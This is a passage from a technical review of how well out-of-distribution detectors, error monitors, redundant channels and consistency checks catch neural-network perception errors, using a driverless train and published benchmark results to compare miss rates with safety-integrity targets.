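Alarms tend to cluster on neighbouring images, so there are fewer separate interruptions. If each false alarm lasts for 50 images, or five seconds, the train has 36 false alarms an hour, one every 100 seconds. Unfamiliar objects would also stay in view for about 50 images, so the train would meet one every 14 hours. The proportion of alarms that are true stays the same.

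For half of all alarms to be true, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.007 percent without missing more unfamiliar images. The detector would need to separate familiar from unfamiliar images far better, particularly when the familiar ones are highly unusual. Collecting more unfamiliar test images would not achieve this.

Researchers often evaluate out-of-distribution (OOD) detection with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

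Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in use. Suppose one scores 90 percent of unfamiliar images higher than every familiar image, and the other 10 percent lower than every familiar image. Its AUROC is 90 percent, and it can catch nine in ten unfamiliar images with no false alarms. A second detector scores every unfamiliar image higher than 90 percent of the familiar images but lower than the remaining 10 percent. Its AUROC is also 90 percent, but at a false alarm rate of 5 percent it catches none of the unfamiliar images.

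Published error rates also follow different conventions. Zhang and colleagues set the detector to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar images and report the share of familiar images it rejects. A reader who mistakes that figure for the share of unfamiliar images the detector misses could badly misjudge the detector.

### Near and far unfamiliar classes

Benchmarks usually treat one image collection as familiar and collections with other classes as unfamiliar. *OpenOOD* (2022), the predecessor of *OpenOOD v1.5*, distinguishes near collections, which show new classes in a similar style, from far ones, which also look obviously different. For a network trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs, the near collections contain other everyday objects, and the far ones contain digits, textures and scenes. On the railway, a new type of maintenance trolley would be a near case, and a test pattern from the camera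 would be a far one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detectors on networks that developers had trained in the usual way, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Their 2023 results include these AUROC values, in percent:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
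| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH, which removes many of the smaller activations in a late layer, performed best of these detectors on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found no detector that was consistently best. ASH and ReAct also did much worse on transformers than on ResNet-50. The train's developers therefore cannot assume that a detector's published ranking will hold on their own network.

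On near classes, the newer methods improve little on plain softmax confidence. The highest value for ImageNet, 82.2 percent, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that mixes altered copies of each image. Even this combination rated the familiar image as more unusual than the unfamiliar one in almost one of five random pairs. The gap between near and far on ImageNet is large partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted those collections by how difficult they were for detectors. They sorted the CIFAR-10 collections by content, and there the gap is smaller, but near classes are still harder to detect.

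Some older results look better than they should. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier researchers tuned their detectors on the same unfamiliar images they used for the final test. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses separate classes for tuning. Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 images from one unfamiliar collection and 1,305 from another because their content overlapped with the familiar classes.

Developers can also train the network with examples of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, one such method, outlier exposure, reached an AUROC of 88.3 percent for near classes, compared with 80.3 percent for softmax confidence. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to the similarity between the training outliers and one of the near test collections. On far classes, outlier exposure reached only 81.4 percent, and several detectors that used no outliers did better. Hundreds of pictures of furniture might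 help the train's network to recognise a sofa as unusual, but they would be less useful for a fallen cable.

### Familiar classes with a changed appearance

In most of these tests, the familiar images look much like the training images, but a camera on a train also records known objects in fog and darkness. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a "full-spectrum" test, which also counts blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of ImageNet's classes as familiar. The AUROC for near classes fell by more than ten points for most detectors. For softmax confidence, it fell from 76.0 to 60.8 percent.

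MOS, which groups the classes before looking for unfamiliar images, declined the least, from 72.9 to 66.2 percent. AugMix also helped, raising the AUROC of one detector by more than eight points, perhaps because a network trained on varied images relies less on superficial features.

Alarms on these altered images may be useful in a safety monitor, although Zhang and colleagues regard them as a fault because a person would still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. ResNet-50 classified 76.2 percent of the ordinary ImageNet images correctly but only 54.4 percent of the wider familiar set, so many of the alarms counted as false in this test may have been on wrong answers, which the train's developers would want to know about.

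### Detectors based on pictures and text

CLIP is a vision-language model trained to match pictures with their captions. Developers can use it as a classifier without training it on their own classes by writing a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP converts the picture and the descriptions into lists of numbers, which are compared to measure how similar the picture is to each description. Developers can apply softmax to these similarities, as they would to an ordinary network's class scores, and reject pictures that match none of the descriptions well.

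Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained only on ImageNet. All three used the same basic transformer design, but DINOv2 learned from a large collection of pictures without captions. CLIP was substantially better than the ImageNet network at detecting far classes, both in ordinary tests and when familiar classes changed in appearance. The comparison between CLIP and the ImageNet network was inconclusive on near classes. DINOv2, with a simple classifier trained on top, beat the ImageNet network in every comparison.

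This was an early test of CLIP, because most detectors were not compatible with it. The comparison included only one detector designed for CLIP, which was equivalent to softmax confidence, and Zhang and colleagues expected better methods to improve the results.

The training data for a model such as CLIP probably included pictures of sofas, so a sofa is unfamiliar only in the sense that it is missing from the railway's list of classes. Adding descriptions of objects that do not belong on a track might therefore help. Developers would still have to think of each object, or write a description general enough to cover a sofa, a cable and whatever else might fall there. Even then, a model that recognises sofas in living rooms may overlook one that covers 1 percent of a dark image.

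### When unfamiliar images cannot be learned

Better detectors cannot remove every limit. If some unfamiliar images are indistinguishable from familiar ones, any detector must treat the two alike. Suppose a share *s* of unfamiliar images follows exactly the same distribution as the familiar images. A detector that rejects a share *α* of familiar images can then catch at most

$$s\alpha+(1-s)$$

of the unfamiliar ones. With *s* = 0.3 and *α* = 0.05, that is 71.5 percent, however much data the developers collect. On the railway, this could happen if a new kind of cable is too thin for the camera to resolve, so that the image is the same with and without it.

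The formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* excludes such overlap by calling a source out-of-distribution only if nearly all of its images come from regions where familiar images almost never occur. A perfect detector then exists in principle, but developers have to find it from a limited number of training images, which alone do not determine where the familiar region ends.

A simple model shows why. Suppose there are 2,000 equally common kinds of image, of which 1,000, chosen at random, are familiar. The training set contains only 500 of the familiar kinds. Nothing in it distinguishes the other 500 from the 1,000 unfamiliar kinds, so on average any detector must reject both groups at the same rate. If the detector may reject at most 5 percent of all familiar images, it can reject at most 10 percent of those from the 500 kinds missing from the training set. No detector can therefore catch more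 than 10 percent of the unfamiliar images on average.

Detection is possible because a new photograph of an empty track resembles earlier ones more than it resembles a photograph of a sofa. Every detector therefore depends on an assumption about similarity. Using the Mahalanobis distance means assuming that each class forms a roughly elliptical cloud, while Henzinger and colleagues assume that late layers respond similarly to images of the same class and differently to images of other classes. Such an assumption can fail for an object that falls on the track even if it held for every dataset in a benchmark.

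Detectors that use the same activations can also fail together. The train's network learned to distinguish "obstacle" from "clear", and its training did not require it to preserve information about objects it had never seen. If a late layer produces identical activations for an empty track and a track with a sofa on it, then the Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance, energy score, activation pattern and box check at that layer will also be identical, so running all five would not help. The raw image still contains the sofa, so an autoencoder or a separately trained model such as DINOv2 might detect it, as might a monitor of an earlier layer if the difference is still present there.

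## How well monitors catch errors in tests

Most published scores for OOD detectors measure how well a detector separates a familiar image collection from an unfamiliar one. The driverless train needs a monitor that stops wrong answers, but a detector can separate two collections perfectly while missing most of the network's errors.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Suppose the train's developers test a detector on 10,000 summer images, which resemble the network's training images, and 10,000 images taken in snow. The detector accepts all the summer images and rejects all the snow images, so its AUROC is 100 percent. Suppose also that the network gets 10 of the summer images (0.1 percent) and 200 of the snow images (2 percent) wrong. The detector catches all 200 errors in snow, but it also rejects the 9,800 correct answers there and misses all 10 errors in summer.

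Guérin and colleagues measured how often this happens, using three standard image collections as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with deliberate attacks. They tested each pairing on two network designs, for a total of 54 test cases.

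Researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector by giving it the correct label, familiar or unfamiliar, for every image. The detector should do best in the tests with new classes, because the network is wrong on every unfamiliar image in them. Even so, it missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in over half of these cases, because the network also made errors on familiar images. It did worse with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

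The 7 percent figure is misleadingly low because the test contains so many unfamiliar images. A network with 93 percent accuracy makes 700 errors on 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 errors on 10,000 images of new classes. A perfect OOD detector then misses 700 of 10,700 errors, or 6.5 percent. Suppose that on the railway, one image in 10,000 shows a new kind of object, and that the network gets all of those wrong, along with one in a thousand of the rest. In a million images, it makes 100 errors on new objects and about 1,000 on familiar ones, so the same detector misses 91 percent of the errors.

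Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and the box monitor. The ranking changed when they scored the monitors on catching wrong answers instead of detecting unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images. The box monitor was clearly the best at catching errors, but the OOD test did not show this. Developers who chose a monitor by its OOD score could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

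A monitor may catch errors in fog but miss them in snow. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend testing it on every threat the safety analysis identifies and counting wrong predictions for each one.

*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) outlines how to build monitors for systems that combine several kinds of data, such as a program that diagnoses heart disease from ultrasound images, cardiographs and patient records. Developers list the system's requirements, find the inputs and intermediate results where a failure could violate them, and assign a monitor to each. The paper suggests checking a monitor by testing whether it flags artificially altered data as out-of-distribution (OOD). This is much easier than measuring the network's accuracy on all plausible inputs, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers the monitor catches.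 The paper relies on earlier studies for evidence that the methods work and includes no new experiments, so it gives no miss rates for its framework.

### Errors removed, errors remaining and correct answers lost

A safety assessor needs to know how a monitor performs at the threshold the train will use. At that threshold, the safety gain is the share of images where the monitor removes an error, the residual hazard is the share where an error remains, and the availability cost is the share where a correct answer is lost. The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the misclassification rate, so a monitor can achieve a larger safety gain on a poor network. Developers who compare different networks should therefore look at the residual hazard.

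The train's network makes 1,000 errors in a million images. Hypothetical monitor A catches 40 percent of these errors at a false alarm rate of 1 percent and all of them at 5 percent. Hypothetical monitor B catches 80 percent at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but it scores the other errors no differently from correct answers, so it can catch them all only by rejecting every image. If the ROC curves are straight lines between these points, A has an AUROC of 98.0 percent and B has 89.5 percent.

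| Per million images | A, 1 percent false alarms | B, 1 percent false alarms | A, 5 percent false alarms | B, 5 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors removed | 400 | 800 | 1,000 | 808 |
| Errors remaining | 600 | 200 | 0 | 192 |
| Correct answers lost | 9,990 | 9,990 | 49,950 | 49,950 |

At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, monitor A, which has the better AUROC, misses three times as many errors as the other monitor. A is better only if the train can tolerate a false alarm rate above about 3.7 percent, or more than 1,300 false alarms an hour. The AUROC averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates, including those that would keep the train from moving.

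### Softmax confidence against newer methods

For years, researchers on error detection, OOD detection and selective classification rarely tested their methods against one another. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from all three fields on six image collections, including photos from wildlife cameras and microscope images of tissue. The tests covered ordinary images, images with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths, new subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes.

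They scored each method by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). If *R*ₖ is the error rate among the *k* most confident of *N* answers, then

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k$$

A lower AURC is better. Unlike the AUROC, it also improves when the classifier is more accurate. ConfidNet, the trained error detector, ranked errors better than dropout sampling on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout sampling made the classifier itself more accurate, and it had the better AURC on both collections, for example 6.7 against 7.3 percent on CIFAR-100.

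No method beat the softmax baselines, plain or averaged over dropout runs, across the whole range of tests. On the wildlife pictures, ConfidNet had an AURC of 14.3 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for plain softmax confidence. The Mahalanobis distance, which Jaeger and colleagues tested on a transformer, did well when the new images looked completely different. When house numbers were the familiar data and CIFAR-10 pictures the unfamiliar data, its AURC was 4.9 percent, against 5.3 percent for softmax. On damaged CIFAR-10 images it did worse than softmax, at 1.6 percent against 1.0 percent. This weakness matters for trains, which will meet rain and dirty lenses more often than completely unfamiliar scenes.

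They also found that many researchers had calculated the baseline with too little numerical precision. 32-bit arithmetic rounds 0.99999999 to 1, so the computer loses the order of very high softmax values. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, this affected about 82 percent of images and lowered the AUROC for catching errors from 94.9 to 85.9 percent. Using 64-bit numbers solved the problem. The train's network is also very confident on most images, so its developers should check for the same problem.

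Later work has criticised the measure more than the result. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) concludes that the AURC fails key requirements, and proposes a replacement called AUGRC. One weakness is that the AURC formula gives more weight to more confident errors. Among 10,000 answers, an error with the highest confidence adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking. But if the train's monitor accepts 99 percent of answers, it lets both errors through, and the more confident one is no more dangerous.

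*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the research and reports that elaborate methods rarely detect errors better than simple confidence scores such as softmax confidence. It also cites a comparison on medical images under distribution shift in which no single score was best in all settings.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested whether a monitor detects errors better when it also measures how far an image's activations are from the average for its predicted class. The classifier made 708 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Entropy alone, which measures how evenly the softmax values are spread over the classes, detected these errors with an AUROC of 92.3 percent. Combining entropy and softmax confidence with the activation distance lowered the AUROC to 88.1 percent.

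Gogulapati then used 1,000 labelled images to set thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5 percent. From the reported rates, the three measures work out as follows:

| Per 10,000 test images | Entropy | Entropy, softmax confidence and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Errors removed | 534 | 530 |
| Errors remaining | 174 | 178 |
| Correct answers lost | 984 | 1,409 |

The entropy monitor missed a quarter of the errors. The combined monitor missed slightly more and also rejected over 400 more correct answers. This test used a single training run, ordinary images and a very simple distance measure, so a better measure might still help, especially when inputs differ from the training data.

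### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested an ODD monitor, an OOD monitor and a box monitor together on simulated landings. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, to find runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, marked something else, or placed its box too inaccurately. By this strict standard, the detector got 20.2 percent of the images wrong.

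The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from them, gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted:

| Monitors | Errors removed | Errors remaining | Correct answers lost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
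| Box | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| ODD and box | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| OOD and box | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors removed nearly half of the errors, while each alone removed only about a fifth. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, but rejecting more images at random would also remove more errors. The OOD monitor rejected 19.1 percent of all images and caught 20.3 percent of the errors, so it was hardly better than chance. The ODD monitor was only slightly better. The box monitor caught almost as many errors as either of them while rejecting about half as many images.

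All three monitors together rejected about 41 percent of the images, and the detector was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the rest. Adding the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor to the other two did not make the accepted answers more reliable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the operational design domain (ODD) monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the permitted approach cone even when the detector finds the runway. The OOD monitor was also deliberately simple.

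Dario and colleagues then altered the test images with brightening, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. In six of these 15 settings, the OOD monitor missed no errors, but it also rejected at least 99.8 percent of the images, so it would have caught nearly every error whatever the detector did. With medium-strength blur resembling a view through frosted glass, it missed 85 percent of the errors. The box monitor missed 94 percent of the errors under the strongest noise.

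The OOD monitor would pass the test that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest if the developers altered the images with noise, but would fail it if they used frosted blur. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Thresholds for unexpected conditions

Many researchers divide one set of unfamiliar images in half, tune their monitor on one half and test it on the other. The test then covers only the kind of shift used for tuning. Suppose a monitor scores correct answers at up to 5, errors in fog at around 9 and errors in snow at around 6. Developers who tune it on fog might choose a threshold of 7, which works very well in fog but misses most errors in snow.

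Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared ways of choosing the threshold. They tested 24 monitors, made from four methods, three image collections and two network designs, against nine threats each. For every pairing, they tuned the threshold on four sets of images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and the threat used in the test
- familiar images and the eight other threats
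- familiar images and all nine threats

Thresholds worked best when tuned on both familiar images and images of the tested threat. Dang and colleagues conclude that developers cannot expect comparable results when the threat is unknown, which casts doubt on many published scores. Developers who had images of a threat would normally also use them to train the network. The study compares the average ranks of the four approaches, so it shows which ones tend to work better but not how many more errors get through on an unexpected threat.

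Tuning on a wide range of other threats did not solve the problem. Such a mixture includes altered images that look very unusual but that the network gets right, as well as attacks that cause errors on images that look almost normal. The scores for right and wrong answers then spread out and overlap, and the best threshold for the mixture can be too strict or too lenient for a new threat. With no information about the threat, tuning on familiar images alone worked best.

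The result also depended on which score the researchers chose the threshold to maximise. They first used the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are true. In 116 of 864 experiments, this produced a monitor that rejected every test image. If 90 percent of the images used for tuning are errors, rejecting everything gives an F1 score of about 95 percent. They then tried the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. Compared with using F1 on a more balanced mixture of images, this produced fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

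A threshold set with a statistical guarantee can also fail under a new shift in the data. Jaeger and colleagues used Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure to limit the error rate among accepted answers to 15 percent on CIFAR-100. The limit held on ordinary test images but began to fail on damaged ones. They suggest that requiring more statistical confidence when setting the threshold might offset some of the shift's effect, but they consider guarantees under unknown shifts an open problem.

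### How far the measured miss rates are from one in 10,000

The train's monitor may miss only 0.01 percent of the network's errors. The miss rates that researchers have measured are hundreds or thousands of times higher:

| Monitor and test | Measured by | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Miss rate compared with 0.01 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet, handwritten digits | Corbière and colleagues | 3.3 percent | 5 percent | 330 times |
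| Box monitor, average of 54 cases | Guérin and colleagues | 23 percent | not stated | 2,300 times |
| Entropy, CIFAR-10 | Gogulapati | 25 percent | 11 percent | 2,500 times |
| SelfChecker, average of ten pairings | Xiao and colleagues | 39 percent | 2 percent | 3,900 times |
| Three runway monitors together | Dario and colleagues | 52 percent | 39 percent | 5,200 times |

The tests differ too much to rank the monitors. ConfidNet's test contained so few errors that its true miss rate could be as high as about 8 percent. The box monitor's figure comes from tests with many altered and unfamiliar images. On average, about a third of its alarms were false.

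A monitor whose alarms are often correct can also miss many errors. When the activation-pattern monitor of Cheng and colleagues raised an alarm on a traffic sign, the network was wrong 55 percent of the time. That share is unusually high, but it does not measure how many errors the monitor missed.

With the entropy monitor's detection and false-alarm rates, the train would act on about 9 wrong answers an hour instead of 36, but it would have about 3,800 false alarms an hour. The train might do worse than this, because Gogulapati's classifier was wrong on 7 percent of images, and the rarer errors of a more accurate network may be harder to detect.

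These tests are also too small to confirm a miss rate of 0.01 percent. Even if the entropy monitor had caught all 708 errors, we could conclude only that its miss rate was below about 0.42 percent under the zero-failure rule, which is 42 times the required rate. The runway detector made about 447 errors on the unaltered test images, so catching all of them would have supported a limit of about 0.67 percent.

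## Redundant channels, consistency checks and safe states

None of the monitors tested so far comes close to a miss rate of one in 10,000. Engineers of conventional safety equipment rarely expect a single part to be that reliable. They build several channels, each with its own sensor and program, and add a simple device called a voter that compares the channels' outputs. If three channels each miss one obstacle in a hundred and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same obstacle about once in a million.

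### Six channels on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this idea to driverless freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h on ordinary open track. The detector has three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and one that uses conventional image processing without machine learning. Each channel has its own camera, processor board and power supply. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and a voter brakes the train as soon as the three modules disagree. An obstacle therefore goes unreported only if all six channels miss it.

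The tolerable hazard rate is one unreported obstacle in ten million hours, the upper limit of SIL 3. Gleirscher and colleagues consider this strict enough because a freight train that hits something endangers fewer people than a passenger train. They assume that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles and that the train meets two obstacles a day, a figure that also covers spells of unusable images, such as in dense fog. Each obstacle counts as a single demand, however many images show it. A module then misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016, of the obstacles:

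| Modules that must agree | Chance that all miss an obstacle | Unreported obstacles per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times too high |
| Two | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | twice too high |
| Three | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 290 times lower |

For one module, the 2023 paper mistakenly gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which would require 0.9 obstacles a day instead of the two used as input. Peleska and colleagues give the correct rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour in their later report. The error does not affect the result for three modules.

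The 4 percent miss rate is an assumption, not a measurement of this detector. In published reports, neither kind of channel has a miss rate below 2 percent, and when Peleska and colleagues wrote their report, no public collection of railway obstacle images existed. Even if every channel missed one obstacle in ten, the same multiplication would give 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which still meets the target. Six channels this poor meet it only because the calculation multiplies their miss rates, which is valid only if their misses are independent.

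The calculation also assumes that the voter works. If the voter ignored more than about one reported obstacle in 830,000, the system would miss the target even if every other part worked perfectly. This requirement is demanding, but a voter only compares a few signals, and Gleirscher and colleagues require its developers to follow the rules for SIL 4.

Requiring six channels to agree that the track is clear also increases the number of needless stops. The network in the invented train example raises 17.8 false alarms an hour on the open line, so six such channels would raise about 107, assuming that their false alarms do not coincide. Peleska and colleagues suggest that the train could eventually continue if two of the three modules reported a clear track. With channels that miss 4 percent of obstacles, this rule would leave 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ obstacles an hour unreported, six times the target. To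 meet the target, the channels would have to miss no more than about 2.5 percent of obstacles.

The railway standard for signalling electronics, EN 50129, accepts such redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. A network's blind spots come from its training, so a second network does not count as protection against them under the standard, even though it might not share them. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore want to certify the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products that allows for errors from imperfect training.

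### Obstacles that every channel misses

If the other two modules also miss 1 percent of the obstacles that one module misses, the hazard rate becomes

$$\frac{2}{24}\times 0.0016\times 0.01 \approx 1.3\times 10^{-6}\ \text{per hour}$$

This is 13 times the target and almost 4,000 times the rate for independent modules. The modules can meet the target only if they share fewer than one in 1,300 of their misses.

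Channels that share no hardware can still miss the same obstacles, because some obstacles are hard for every camera to detect. Suppose 1 percent of obstacles are thin grey cables, and each channel misses half of the cables and about 3.5 percent of everything else, which still makes 4 percent overall. Even if the six channels err independently on each cable, all six miss one cable in 64. The hazard rate is then 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 130 times the target.

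The correlation between two channels' errors measures how far they fail together. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both channels always fail on the same images. Gottschalk and colleagues, at the University of Wuppertal, use it to calculate how often two channels with the same error rate *p* are both wrong:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

In the cable example, the correlation *ρ* is only about 0.06. Even the most diverse networks in the study had a correlation of 0.6. At that value, two channels that each miss 4 percent of obstacles would both miss 2.5 percent of them, instead of the 0.16 percent expected if their errors were independent.

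Their experiments tested what makes networks fail together. Pairs of small networks trained on the same handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate halves of the data reduced it to 0.58, but changing the network design or the random starting weights made almost no difference. A training method that penalised shared errors brought the correlation below 0.3 but lowered the networks' average accuracy from about 91 to 72 percent.

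Gottschalk and colleagues also trained groups of five networks, each of which got about 9 percent of the letters wrong. All five were wrong on about 4 percent of the letters, compared with about one in 170,000 if their errors had been independent. Errors were most strongly correlated on the letters where a pair of networks was most confident. The correlation there was close to 1, so comparing the two answers would have revealed almost none of the errors. Wrong labels may explain part of this, since two networks that correctly read a mislabelled letter both count as wrong.

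Giving each network a different view worked better. When five networks each received a view of three-dimensional digits from a different direction, the average correlation fell to about 0.24. All five were still wrong on about 3 percent of the digits, whereas independent errors would have coincided on only about 0.1 percent. Gottschalk and colleagues call these results preliminary and caution that they do not carry over directly to sensors as different as a camera and a radar. They also did not test a network against conventional image processing, the pairing proposed for the freight train.

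An older experiment also gives reason for caution about that pairing. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a missile-defence task. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test inputs, and 23 of the programs were right on more than 99.9 percent of them. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Although the students had worked separately, some had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

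Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for independence. For each test image, a program identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test, a standard check for a relationship between two variables, then compares the two sets of pixels. If there is a relationship, the developers retrain the network or change its design. However, two channels can rely on different pixels when they recognise an obstacle and still both miss the same cable. A test on a limited number of images can also easily fail to detect a correlation of 0.06.

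Counting shared misses directly would be more convincing, but it requires very many obstacles. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that the modules share fewer than one in 1,300 misses requires about 4,000 misses by one module, none of them shared by both others. If that module misses one obstacle in 625, the test needs 2.5 million obstacles, which would take 3,400 years for a train that meets two a day. Testing the complete detector as a single unit requires the same number. Gottschalk and colleagues also conclude that, for cars, proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

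Redundancy can still make a train considerably safer, but the developers cannot multiply the miss rates of six channels and present the result as a measured hazard rate.

### Answers that contradict each other

Checks can also find inconsistencies within a single channel. At 20 metres a second, the train moves two metres between images, so a stationary obstacle 200 metres ahead should be 198 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. A person needs about a second to walk off the track, so if the network's output changes from "obstacle" to "clear" between two consecutive images, at least one of the outputs is probably wrong. There is probably also an error if an object appears to jump 100 metres closer or a pedestrian appears to be six metres tall.

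These checks need no labels, so developers can easily run them on months of recordings and collect thousands of suspicious images. However, the checks don't show which answer is wrong. An obstacle that vanishes after one image may be a tree that the network then missed, or a false alarm that ended. To be safe, a monitor has to treat it as a tree until several more images show a clear track.

Consistency checks compare neighbouring images, so they only catch errors that come and go. If a network labels a fallen tree "clear" in fifty images in a row, the check finds nothing wrong. Without the radar, a 1 percent share of such lasting misses is enough to put the invented train outside SIL 1.

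Comparisons over time are more useful for detecting a failing sensor. In the freight-train design, a camera should report a fault when consecutive images are identical and show no recognisable shapes, which suggests fog, or when they look like white noise, which suggests snow or a sandstorm. The voter also reports a fault if two channels disagree for a long time. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to notice bad weather, so they leave weather out of their argument for independence. Neither camera check would detect light fog that hides a distant tree but leaves the nearby rails visible.

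### Enforcing rules on inputs and outputs

If developers can write a safety rule down, a program can enforce it rather than only report violations. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) adds a final layer to a classifier. This layer reorders the class scores whenever they break a stated rule. The paper's main example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five numbers, such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, and score five pieces of advice: no change, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One rule forbids "no change" from having the highest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Earlier research had shown that the trained networks break some of their developers' rules.

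The added layer checks whether a rule applies to the current input. If the scores break the rule, the layer rearranges them into a permitted order, keeping the network's original first choice when a permitted order allows it. Leino and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the rules unless the rules contradict one another, in which case the layer gives no answer. The correction takes less than a millisecond, and the time does not depend on the network's size.

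The proof covers only the rule. Forbidding "no change" still leaves the choice between turning left and right to training. A program must also be able to tell from the input whether the rule applies, which is easy with a distance and an angle but not with the pixels of a camera image. The train's developers could instead write a rule on another sensor's data, for example that the network must never output "clear" while the radar reports an object within braking distance, but the guarantee would then depend on the radar's accuracy.

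In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) changed the input instead. They trained a network to move a simulated robot along a 50-inch line towards a goal while an obstacle crossed its path. In 100,000 random runs, the robot succeeded in 90.35 percent, failed harmlessly in 4.18 percent and hit the obstacle in 5.47 percent. In every collision, the goal was at least 38.47 inches away.

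The researchers therefore added what they call a safety function, which replaced any more distant goal with one just under 38 inches away. The robot kept moving after it reached the nearer goal, so it could still reach the original one. In another 100,000 runs, the collision rate fell to 0.007 percent, a more than 700-fold reduction. The success rate rose to 95.19 percent because the robot now waited for the obstacle to pass before moving on. O'Brien and colleagues had not expected the higher success rate, and they do not expect safety functions to improve success in general.

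Seven collisions in 100,000 runs of up to 100 seconds still amount to about one every 400 hours, 250 times the SIL 1 limit. The method also had unusually good conditions, because three numbers fully described every possible run and a limit on one of them covered nearly all the collisions. A limit on one variable would seldom cover so many of an image classifier's errors, and O'Brien and colleagues leave perception to future work. A similar limit could still help the train if tests showed, for example, that the network misses most obstacles beyond 600 metres. The developers could then cap the train's speed so that it can always stop within 600 metres.

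### What an alarm can trigger

The value of all these checks depends on what the machine can do after an alarm. A safe state is a condition that it can enter without creating a new hazard. The options differ greatly from one setting to another:

| Setting | Possible response | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Freight train | Brake to a stop | Long stopping distance, blocked line |
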